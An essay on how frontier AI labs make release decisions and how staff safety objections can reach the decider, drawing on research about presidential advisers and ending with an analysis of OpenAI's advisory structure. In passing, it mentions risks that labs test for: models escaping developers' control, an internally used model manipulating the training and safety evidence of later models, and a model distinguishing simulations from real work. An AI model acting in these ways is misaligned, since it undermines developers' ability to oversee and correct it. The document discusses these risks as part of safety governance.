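# Designing release decisions at AI labs so that safety objections are heard

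## How a lab decides to release a model, and where objections enter

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models close to the limit of what the technology can do. Before releasing a new model to the public, a lab's staff test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it might escape its developers' control. Someone senior then decides whether to release the model, release it with conditions, delay it, or withhold it.

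Many labs set out their procedure in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the detail in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks concerns tests and safeguards, and much less concerns what happens when an employee looks at the results and thinks the company is about to make a mistake. A safety dissent is a reasoned objection of this kind, from someone inside the process who thinks a proposed release or internal use is not safe enough.

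### One release, from training to monitoring

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the whole sequence, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) arranges similar steps somewhat differently.

During training, the first stage, the people likely to object are researchers who see a model misbehave and security engineers who doubt that its surroundings can contain it. Nobody has asked for their view, because no release is being considered yet. Their evidence is mostly logs of what the model did, so they have nothing to support an objection if nobody monitors the run. OpenAI acknowledged a gap of this sort in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier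 AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation be written before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. People with objections could then challenge what the documentation claims.

The lab then evaluates the model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do for someone who tries hard to misuse it. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides beforehand what score on each would suggest that the model may have reached a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which the lab's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt). The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. If the advisers want more evidence, experts attack the model by hand or run laboratory studies. Alignment evaluations test whether the model behaves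 as its developers intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. OpenAI concedes that each method has limitations.

The typical objector at this stage is an evaluator who believes the tests understate the model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026), in its public record of changes to its policy, admits that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. An evaluator's objection is often that testing is unfinished, but when a launch date is near, that warning can end up as a blank in a table. If a score falls just under the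 threshold, the next reviewers may see only "threshold not reached", without the evaluator's doubts about it. The evaluators' place in the company can also be uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the lab has to show that it can contain the danger. OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, how well those protections work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the evidence. Red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model's defences, are natural objectors because they can present a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals), which is some of the most concrete evidence in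 this field. It is harder to show how much the jailbreak matters. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but an outside critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the passages on safeguards specify no level of assurance. Without an agreed standard, a serious weakness can be reduced to one line under "limitations". OpenAI also expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next, so an objection to an old one can sound like an attempt to reopen a settled question.

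Both reports go to an advisory body, which reviews the safety evidence and makes a recommendation but does not decide. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group. Such a body can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose conditions or stronger protections. Its members may object themselves, though they rely mostly on what the testers wrote down. If five of seven members favour release, the group recommends release, and the chief executive may never learn that the other two disagreed unless someone records their views. At Anthropic, experts instead draft a Risk Report, separate internal reviewers check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the decision-makers receive the report with the reviewers' feedback. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. For a significantly more capable model released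 in between, version 3.0 of its policy required a published discussion of what had changed, but no such round of reviewer comments.

The decider is the person or body whose decision is final unless someone appeals it. At OpenAI that is the chief executive or a delegate. At Anthropic the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. Objections come from the advisers and from any senior safety staff with direct access, and the decider weighs them against what they hear about customers, rivals and costs. The decider can also take a middle course and release the model with conditions. For example, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for users they have vetted.

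An override is a decision to proceed against a safety recommendation or a recorded dissent. The decider may have excellent reasons for it, and the dissenter may never hear them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company writes down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This is useful discipline, but it produces a justification of the release, not a reply to the dissenter, and the justification could be coherent without addressing the dissenter's objection.

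Board oversight usually comes late. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, ordinarily receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback after the executives have approved the report. A director who objects relies on documents that management sent or the director thought to request, and the model may already be public.

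Evidence improves after release because real users try things that no tester thought of. More people can also object. OpenAI counts employees, users, regulators and the press among those who may bring an incident to its attention. Their objections have facts behind them, but acting on them is harder than delaying a release, because the lab would have to restrict a product people already rely on. If the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot take them back.

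### Internal deployment

A lab's staff often use a model well before the public does. This internal deployment, which can also happen without any public release, carries different risks from a public launch. The tools may be less restricted than the public product, and the model may work on sensitive code or help to train its successor. One concern listed in Anthropic's policy is that such a model could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

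So internal use needs its own, usually earlier, go/no-go decision. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its own staff will use, if they substantially advance the frontier. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for hacking ability needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a model at the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has recently made the separation between internal and external use more visible. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment under separate headings, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives internal deployment its own section. Anthropic publishes a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. The discussion informs outsiders, but it comes too late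 for anyone who thought the company should not have started using the model.

The main risk for someone who objects to internal use is raising the objection too late. A public launch has a date and a list of people who must sign off, but internal access can spread from one team to the next, and half the company may already be using the model by the time someone asks whether it should be used.

### Why informed people disagree

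AI safety and security experts disagreed about the changes OpenAI made to its framework in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), though they had all read the same document. People can disagree just as honestly about a release, for reasons that more goodwill would not remove.

One source of objections is the uncertainty of the tests. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts keep revealing more. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded in the same notice that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in a coming model, Astra.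 More tests followed, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. In the three and a half weeks between the two announcements, a sensible person could have believed either that Astra had reached the critical level or that it had not.

Alignment results leave even more room for disagreement. Futurum Group reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity misalignment flags as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who favours release sees an improvement, but a colleague who suspects that the model can tell a simulation from real work may accept the count without being reassured. They disagree largely about whether the objector must show that the model is dangerous or the lab must show that it is safe. OpenAI has at times taken the cautious side, treating models as over a threshold because it could not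 rule out that they were.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. A model that can find security flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too, and a delay keeps it from defenders and everyone else. Safeguards take money and computing power. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research from tighter security. A lab that delays may also fall behind its rivals. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen.

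The argument is serious, but it is also very convenient, because a lab in a race can make it about nearly any release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put some limits on its use. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it confirms the facts, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's executives need approval from the board and the Trust whenever comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision.

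Finally, the harms at issue are rare and hard to measure. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A clean record is weak evidence about events this rare. If one release in 200 led to such a disaster, a lab would still have about a 90% chance of getting through 20 releases without one (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). Its clean record would hardly distinguish it from a lab whose releases carried no such risk.

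Small differences in how advisers judge the chance of disaster then decide whether the lab releases the model. For example, a month of extra work might cost the lab and its users $300 million but rule out a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. An adviser who puts the chance of that disaster at 1 in 200 expects the month to save $1 billion, and would wait. One who puts it at 1 in 2,000 expects the month to save $100 million, and would release. Present evaluations are unlikely to show which estimate is right, and people with a stake in the launch may find the lower one easier to believe.

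### Five tests of real weight

A lab can make sure that an objection has some effect, though it cannot promise objectors that they will win. Five tests for whether an objection has this effect follow from the ways that objections go unheard.

1. The dissent reaches the decider unfiltered. The decider reads it in the dissenter's own words or hears it in person. A slide that mentions "some remaining concerns" does not count.
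2. It can cause a delay. It arrives while the decision is still open, and someone has the power to hold the release until the lab has looked into it. A few days may be enough.
3. The decider must answer it with reasons. The answer has to meet the argument the dissenter made, preferably in writing, so that others can check it later against what happened.
4. The dissenter can appeal. Someone other than the decider, with the power to change the decision, considers the case before the release makes the question moot.
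5. It does not cost the dissenter their job. Quieter penalties matter as well, such as a lost promotion or no invitation to the next review.

A lab can pass any of these tests on paper and fail it in practice, so the wording of its rules matters. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation when they report possible noncompliance with the policy. An employee who thinks that a release follows every rule but is still unsafe has no noncompliance to report. OpenAI's framework is broader because the company invites concerns about how it implements the framework as well as about violations, but this is still not a plain right to object to a release. The other four tests also depend on job security. People who expect to suffer for objecting will keep quiet, so a lack of recorded dissent may mean that staff agree or that they are afraid.

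A lab can overrule a dissenter and still pass. Suppose a chief executive reads an objection, delays the launch for a week, has someone independent repeat the disputed test, explains in writing why the release will go ahead, and lets the board review the exchange. The executive has heard the dissenter, and the process was sound even if the release later goes badly, just as a careless process can precede a release that goes well. If every objection were a veto, the most cautious person on the staff would make the decision, or whoever wanted to delay another team's launch, and a specialist in one risk may know little about the others or about the effects of a delay. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of a lab. Zero overrides may only mean that the advisers have learned to recommend what the chief executive already wants.

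## What research on presidential advisers recommends

Advisers who learn to recommend what their leader already wants are an old problem in government, and political scientists have studied it most closely in the White House. A president deciding whether to enter a war depends on departments with their own interests and on aides who want to keep their jobs. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation in Vietnam, several scholars asked whether a better process would have led to better decisions. In an influential answer, *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the Stanford political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed multiple advocacy, a system in which a leader hears balanced, structured argument from advocates of competing options.

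### Multiple advocacy

When government departments disagree over policy, a president can have a central staff do the analysis and keep the disputes out of the Oval Office, or let the departments bargain until they reach a deal. George was unhappy with both approaches. Central analysis can discourage people from disagreeing at all, and bargaining favours the strongest department, which may not be the best informed. He preferred multiple advocacy, in which the departments keep arguing, someone manages the argument, and the president then decides.

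This gives the executive three duties. The first is to make sure that the advocates together cover the range of interesting options. Each serious option needs a person who will argue for it, from outside the government if necessary, because staff can pad a written list with straw men to make the preferred option look good. The second duty is to equalise the advocates' resources or compensate for the differences. The third is to find and correct faults in the process before they affect the choice.

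George thought the system could work only if there was no gross imbalance among the advocates in information, competence, status or skill at persuasion. He also counted access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press as resources. An official who argues alone against a department with hundreds of analysts can take part in the debate but is unlikely to win it.

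The president must also take part. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, writes that before the Korean War Harry Truman attended only 12 of the 57 meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), the body that advises presidents on foreign policy and defence. Departments sent their proposals to the council without any staff coordination and clashed at the meetings. Once the war began, Truman attended 64 of the remaining 71 meetings.

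Finally, advisers must have enough time to argue. This is the most awkward condition because, as George recognised, a crisis strains multiple advocacy while making it more necessary.

### Nine malfunctions

George identified nine ways in which the process can go wrong. Most of the examples here come from the crises he studied.

1. The leader and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman's advisers defined the situation in a way that left only one course open.
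2. The advisers disagree, but their disagreement leaves out important options. In late 1964 Lyndon Johnson's planners drew up three courses for Vietnam, and none of them was withdrawal.
3. Nobody speaks for an unpopular option. Neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would pay the political price of proposing that the United States give up biological weapons, so the question did not reach the president until Richard Nixon's staff system raised it.
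4. The advisers settle their differences among themselves and bring the leader a unanimous recommendation. According to James Thomson, a former White House aide, Johnson asked for all the options on Vietnam and his advisers converged on bombing the North.
5. The advisers agree privately that the leader must face a hard decision, but nobody says so to the leader. In November 1950, by the political scientist Richard Neustadt's account, officials feared that General MacArthur's advance in Korea would bring China into the war, and none of them took the matter to Truman.
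6. The leader depends on a single channel of information. During the Dominican crisis of April 1965, Washington made a deliberate effort to find a second source only after it had decided to intervene.
7. Only the advocates of a plan have tested its assumptions. The CIA officials who planned the Bay of Pigs landing also judged its chances.
8. An adviser objects, and the leader does not ask anyone qualified to examine the objection. Senator William Fulbright told John F. Kennedy and his advisers that the Bay of Pigs plan was a mistake, and Kennedy ordered no study of the argument.
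9. The leader is impressed by a consensus without finding out how firm it is or how it came about. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger had opposed the same plan in writing but kept quiet in the meetings, where the advisers seemed to agree.

In several of these episodes someone in the government already had doubts, so a president's urging people to be candid would not have helped much. Fulbright stated his objection candidly and Kennedy heard it, but Kennedy lacked an independent judgement of whether it was sound.

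### The honest broker

George wanted the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now usually called the national security adviser, to watch for these faults. He called this role the "custodian-manager". Most later writers call the person in it an honest broker, meaning someone who manages the decision process fairly and does not argue for an outcome.

In George's account, as Burke summarises it, the custodian balances the advocates' resources, strengthens the weaker advocates, and brings in new advisers to argue for unpopular options. The custodian also opens new channels of information, has the premises behind a decision independently evaluated when necessary, and watches the process for dangerous malfunctions. Burke concedes that no adviser has ever done all of this. In his own, more practical version, the custodian sees that views are represented fairly and attends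 to the quality of the process.

Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who became Dwight Eisenhower's first special assistant in 1953, came fairly close. He chaired the Planning Board, where officials from the departments prepared papers for the National Security Council. When members could not fairly resolve a substantial conflict, the board's rules forbade them to suppress or compromise their honest views. Each member could insert a disagreement, "in his own words", into any report sent to the council, so the president received the objection together with the recommendation. At council meetings, Cutler kept the discussion on track and pointed out disagreements that others had blurred.

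Critics found the system slow and bureaucratic, and a Senate subcommittee complained that it produced lowest-common-denominator compromises. Kennedy abolished the Planning Board. His adviser McGeorge Bundy ran a smaller, quicker operation, worked more closely with the president, and argued for policies. Recordings from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 show Bundy mostly giving his own views and seldom testing other people's assumptions or drawing out neglected views.

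George wanted the custodian to stay out of four jobs: advising the president on policy, speaking for it in public, guarding the president's personal political power, and carrying out decisions. Each gives the custodian a stake in the result. A custodian who advocates a policy also writes the agenda, summarises everyone else's papers and sees the president alone, so colleagues have reason to doubt that their arguments reach the president intact. Bundy often told Johnson to explore the Vietnam options more deeply, but, according to Burke, his memos were sometimes slanted towards the courses he preferred. A custodian who has defended a policy on television will find it hard to listen impartially to its critics. Cutler avoided publicity, and Eisenhower seemed to use their private meetings to think out loud. Political work has a similar effect, because other officials stop trusting advice they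 suspect is meant to help win the next election.

Carrying out policy is probably the most dangerous addition to an adviser's role. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Ronald Reagan's NSC staff ran secret arms sales to Iran when they should have been arranging a sceptical review of them. His adviser John Poindexter had some of the proceeds diverted to rebels in Nicaragua. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, found that the staff had taken direct operational control while the NSC's senior members reviewed the project too rarely.

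Every national security adviser since Eisenhower's time has advocated policies to some extent, and not always with bad results. Daalder and Destler write in *In the Shadow of the Oval Office* that the adviser must give the president confidential advice while representing other agencies' views fully and faithfully. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy Review* (2014) examines how Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's adviser, did both. Hadley managed the review fairly, which improved it, and also promoted new policy ideas. The paper attributes his ability to do both mainly to his standing as a credible agent of the president.

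Burke would allow the adviser some advocacy if the departments' positions leave out part of the range of options, the other officials know what the adviser has recommended, and they have a right of appeal. Some of the safeguards are simple. When the first President Bush wanted to decide something at their morning meeting, his adviser Brent Scowcroft would agree, then telephone the other senior officials to ask whether they saw a problem. Colin Powell, while Reagan's adviser, brought a note-taker to private meetings with the president.

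### Brzezinski under Carter

Jimmy Carter's first two years as president offer a closer test of George's rules, because the administration's process came close to George's model. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four decisions from that period: a proposal for deep cuts in Soviet and American nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the normalisation of relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. According to *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990), the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, changed from a broker into an advocate over these four cases.

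Brzezinski was well placed to do so. Mitchell's *Negotiating Strategic Arms Limitations* describes how Carter divided the work between two committees. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance chaired one, on diplomatic, defence and international economic issues. Brzezinski chaired the other, which handled arms control, intelligence policy and crises. He was therefore managing debates on matters for which he also had much of the responsibility.

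Moens agrees with George's basic principles but not with all his prohibitions. If the advisers already think alike, giving them all a fair hearing will not produce a range of options, so Moens thinks the custodian can help by joining the debate. He also thinks the custodian can do some diplomacy and public speaking. In his view, the custodian's disregard for a free flow of information and open participation destroyed the system under Carter. An adviser who disagrees with Vance in Vance's presence may be helping the president, but one who keeps Vance's argument from the president is not, even if that adviser never expresses an opinion. Moens therefore asks presidents to appoint people with a reasonable range of views and to insist on hearing about every policy debate among them.

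### Indochina in 1954 and Vietnam in 1965

The best-known comparison in this literature is Burke and Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality*, which uses declassified records to reconstruct how Eisenhower decided to stay out of Indochina in 1954 and how Johnson decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. The two presidents faced a similar choice, and each had advisers on both sides.

In the spring of 1954 communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed American air strikes to relieve it. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, strongly opposed intervention and commissioned a detailed study of what a war there would require. Under Cutler's rules, such disagreements were supposed to reach the council openly, and Eisenhower usually chaired its meetings. The administration considered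 acting alone, then with allies. Eisenhower would not intervene without support from Congress and other countries. Britain declined to join, the garrison fell in May, and the United States stayed out.

Scholars most admire this process. Burke counts Cutler's brokerage as one factor that helped, and George called the multiple advocacy unusually vigorous and effective. But George also judged that, apart from Ridgway's study, the government's information and analysis were remarkably poor, and that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. Ridgway's study seems to have been formally submitted only in late April, after Eisenhower had decided, although people knew of the general's opposition and that the study was coming.

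In 1965 the US-backed government of South Vietnam seemed unlikely to survive much longer. Johnson approved bombing raids on the North in February, after an attack on American forces at Pleiku, and then a sustained bombing campaign. He sent ground troops in March, and on 28 July he announced what was in effect an open-ended commitment. Burke and Greenstein call the three stages crossing the threshold, incremental escalation and open-ended commitment. A decision made in stages is hard to oppose, because each step looks small and the objector seems to be asking the president to abandon everything already done. Burke found the absence of an honest broker notable here. Bundy might have stopped the sequence and had the whole commitment reviewed, but he had become one of the policy's advocates.

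Johnson did hear dissent from George Ball, the under secretary of state, who argued repeatedly against escalation. In October 1964 Ball wrote a memo of more than sixty pages disputing the case for a wider war and sent it to Bundy and the secretaries of state and defense. Johnson did not read it until February 1965. He paid attention to Ball from then on, and in July he had Ball present the case against sending more troops at a meeting of his advisers. Johnson sent the troops after the other advisers responded to Ball's arguments.

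Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a proposal whatever his own view, although Ball believed his objections. The label was comfortable for them because they could listen to him, congratulate themselves on having heard the other side, and attribute his arguments to the role. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Ball had access and was treated courteously, but he had no staff to match the Pentagon's and no strong allies among the president's closest advisers, and no independent group checked his forecasts. In George's terms, the administration had an advocate for the unpopular option but neglected the other two duties.

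Vice-President Hubert Humphrey was treated worse. After Pleiku, he reportedly made a last attempt to prevent the bombing. According to Townsend Hoopes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, the White House received his views "with particular coldness" and shut him out of its inner councils for months, until he decided to support its policy again. Anyone watching could conclude that people who objected in 1965 either lost influence or made no difference.

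A better process might not have kept Johnson out of the war. Some sources suggest that he had clearly indicated to his advisers more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If so, they may have agreed out of obedience. He also had a motive that no broker could have removed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Johnson believed that if he backed away in Vietnam in 1965, Congress would kill the Great Society, his programme of domestic reform. If that is right, he could have fully understood Ball's objections and still overruled him.

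The two situations differed as well. Eisenhower was deciding whether to rescue a French army, less than a year after the Korean armistice, and as a former supreme commander he could judge an admiral's plan for himself. By 1965 the United States had spent years supporting the government in Saigon. Burke and Greenstein allow for such differences by weighing each president's personality and political surroundings along with his advisory system, but two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

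### Destler's objections and George's reply

I. M. Destler, then at the Brookings Institution, answered George in the same issue of the journal. *Comment* (Destler, 1972) stressed the limits and drawbacks of multiple advocacy. Full debate takes up senior people's time and delays decisions. It also lets more people know what the president is considering, and one of them may leak it. The worry about leaks is hard to dismiss. Robert McFarlane, later one of Reagan's advisers, argued that Nixon's opening to China could not have succeeded through normal channels, because the news would have leaked and ended it.

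Destler's most damaging criticism is that George defined the custodian's role with care but gave very little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. Cabinet secretaries run large departments, and a neutral manager with no policy of their own has little to bargain with. Cutler, the model for the role, seems to have had far less influence than George's custodian would need. The leverage has to come from the president's confidence, and a president may not want the system at all. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen observed, in a passage Destler quotes, that choosing between pieces of advice also means choosing between advisers. A president may prefer not to do this in front of them.

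George accepted that the system had drawbacks and did not propose the full procedure for every decision. He agreed with the management researcher Victor Vroom that quality should weigh heavily in strategic decisions that cannot be reversed, such as going to war. A two-week delay is easier to accept when the decision is a ten-year commitment. He wanted the custodian's responsibility clearly assigned to the special assistant, so that the custodian would have authority. He conceded the most about reluctant presidents, and his later work accepts that an advisory system has to suit the leader who uses it. This is realistic, but it leaves much of Destler's objection unanswered, because a president who dislikes being contradicted most needs multiple advocacy and is least likely to set it up or to support a custodian who tries.

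### Too much disagreement

Thirty years after his original article, George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which describes two dangers, excessive conformity and destructive conflict. They conclude that practices associated with multiple advocacy have helped to improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors. They also report that governments have applied the system unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate. They find that devil's advocates are of some help against conformity, despite serious difficulties in using them. Researchers have also studied devil's advocates in laboratory experiments.

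Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne have since given destructive conflict a name, polythink. *The Polythink Syndrome* defines it as a condition in which members of a decision-making group hold so many divergent opinions and prescriptions that the process becomes disjointed or stops. The book studies eleven American decisions, including the entry into Afghanistan and Iraq and the 2007 troop "surge". Polythink is the opposite of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions by cohesive groups that value unity over dissent. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* places advisory groups on a continuum from unified to fragmented.

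Multiple advocacy depends on a leader who allows argument and then settles it. Burke writes that Reagan let disputes between Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger fester. Frank Carlucci and Colin Powell, who succeeded him as national security adviser, would present both views to Reagan, who listened carefully but gave no guidance. Carlucci sometimes asked Powell after such a meeting, "Was that a yes?" Both sides had been fairly heard, but the staff still did not know what the president had decided, and more advocates would have made this worse.

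### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all of this research consists of comparative case studies, in which scholars reconstruct decisions from documents and interviews and compare them. These studies provide good evidence of how an objection went unheard, but much weaker evidence that hearing it would have changed the outcome.

George acknowledged that his cases concern commitment, intervention and escalation, which he called a special though very important class, and he wanted a broader range of cases. He defined a malfunction as a departure from the steps of rational decision-making. He kept the quality of a decision separate from its results, which also depend on events nobody could foresee. Scholars also tend to study decisions that became famous, often because they went badly, so nobody knows how often the same malfunctions occur in decisions that turn out well.

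Two larger comparisons add a little evidence. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth examined 19 international crises from the Truman to the Nixon administrations, and Patrick Haney examined ten from Truman to the first Bush. Burke cites both as evidence that sound process goes with better decisions. But in both, the decisions with the fewest symptoms of defective decision-making came from Eisenhower's presidency. Much of the support for the honest broker therefore rests on one administration, led by a man who had spent his career working with military staffs. Cutler's system may have improved Eisenhower's decisions, but he may also have wanted such a system because he was already a good decision-maker.

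Two of George's students compared Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs in 1961 with his handling of the Cuban missile crisis 18 months later. They scored both against the psychologist Norman Maier's principles for leading a group, which include protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution after the first. Kennedy violated most of the principles in 1961 and followed them in 1962. This suggests, encouragingly, that a leader can change how he takes advice without changing his personality. But the Bay of Pigs had also taught Kennedy to distrust confident planners, and the improvement did not extend far beyond the missile crisis. In April 1963 Bundy told him that the committee he had used in the crisis had not proved effective at forward planning, except during one extraordinary week in October.

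## Who advises, who decides and who can stop a release

Kennedy improved his decision process because the Bay of Pigs had made him want to. A lab's staff cannot count on their chief executive having learned a similar lesson, so written rules matter most when the chief executive would rather not hear an objection. These rules can give safety reviewers anything from a right to be heard to a right to veto a release. Giving reviewers more power makes their objections harder to ignore, but it also slows releases and can make it harder to tell who was responsible for them.

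### Five degrees of power

In the weakest arrangement, safety advisers only make recommendations, and the decider can reject them without explanation. This is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible, so the chief executive cannot blame a committee if the model causes a disaster. The decider also knows things that the advisers may not, such as what a rival is about to release or how long the company's money will last. But the decider can ignore the advice without consequence, which encourages advisers to recommend whatever the decider already wants.

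A lab can require whoever decides on a release to answer each safety objection with reasons, which might take only an afternoon per objection. To explain why an evaluator is wrong about a jailbreak, an executive first has to understand what the evaluator found. A determined executive can still meet the requirement with a paragraph of reassurance. Company lawyers may also dislike a growing file of written warnings, because plaintiffs could ask for it after an accident. The lab will probably face some pressure to keep objections vague or unwritten as a result.

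Advisers with a delaying power can hold a release for a fixed period while someone examines an objection. In the earlier example, a month of delay cost $300 million, so a five-day hold would cost about $50 million. That is worth paying if the hold lowers the chance of the $200 billion disaster by at least 1 in 4,000. Since the hold expires, advisers can use it without being sure they are right. The power needs limits, such as one hold per objection unless new evidence appears, or it becomes a veto. It also helps little with a problem that takes months to fix. A committee can also delay a release by asking for more information. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up models on other occasions. The testimony appears in a review by Not For Private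 Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

Joint sign-off requires two people to approve a release. Suppose that an executive deciding alone would approve 20% of unsafe releases and block 10% of safe ones. If a second executive with the same record judges independently, the pair would approve only 4% of unsafe releases (0.2 × 0.2) but block 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The drop in unsafe approvals depends on the two executives judging independently. If the second always agrees with the first, the figures stay at 20% and 10%. Each signatory may also assume that the other has read the evidence closely.

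Joint sign-off already lets each signatory block a release. Proposals for a safety veto usually give this power to someone who does not run the company, such as a safety body or a committee of the board. Nobody can then ignore the objection, and product teams have a reason to bring problems to the veto-holder early enough to fix them. But the veto-holder will share the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a useful product, which encourages excessive caution. The chief executive can also deny responsibility for a bad release because the veto-holder allowed it.

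A veto also affects who is appointed. A chief executive risks little by appointing a stubborn adviser who can be ignored, but has a strong reason to choose someone agreeable if the adviser can stop a launch. A veto therefore gives little protection if the chief executive appoints the holder and decides whether to renew the appointment. It helps if the board appoints the holder, the term is long enough to outlast a disagreement, and the board can dismiss the holder only for stated reasons. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because boards can also choose people for compliance.

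A body's influence over a release depends heavily on what happens if it does nothing. If the lab needs the body's approval, it can't release the model until the body acts, but if the body can only reverse a decision, the release goes ahead unless somebody notices the problem, calls a meeting and wins the argument in time. For a committee of part-time directors, this difference may matter more than how the rules describe its authority.

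### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff advisers on the Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Leadership then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The short terms bring in new people, but a member who objects to a release may soon need leadership's approval to stay in the group.

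Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" (block a decision by prolonging the debate). This rule sensibly prevents the group from stopping a release by never finishing its review, which would give it a veto that nobody had decided to give it. But OpenAI could have solved that problem by letting leadership proceed only once a deadline had passed. The clause sets no deadline and requires no explanation, so a chief executive in a hurry could arguably comply with it without ever learning what the advisers thought.

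The group has some authority. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm), decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework, and can ask for deeper tests or outside opinions. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks, which puts an adviser who thinks a launch should wait six months at a disadvantage.

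The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) issued as a beta in December 2023, had the same filibuster clause, yearly rotation and final decider, but it kept the board better informed. Leadership appointed the advisers in consultation with the board. The Preparedness team, the staff who ran the risk evaluations, was to send the advisory group, leadership and the board a monthly report that included any protective actions to consider. When the group's chair forwarded a case to leadership, the board was to receive it too, and OpenAI promised to give directors the appropriate documents without being asked.

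The 2025 version drops these provisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee now has "visibility into processes" and can require reports. The earlier version did not guarantee even the monthly report, because the group's chair or leadership could change its schedule.

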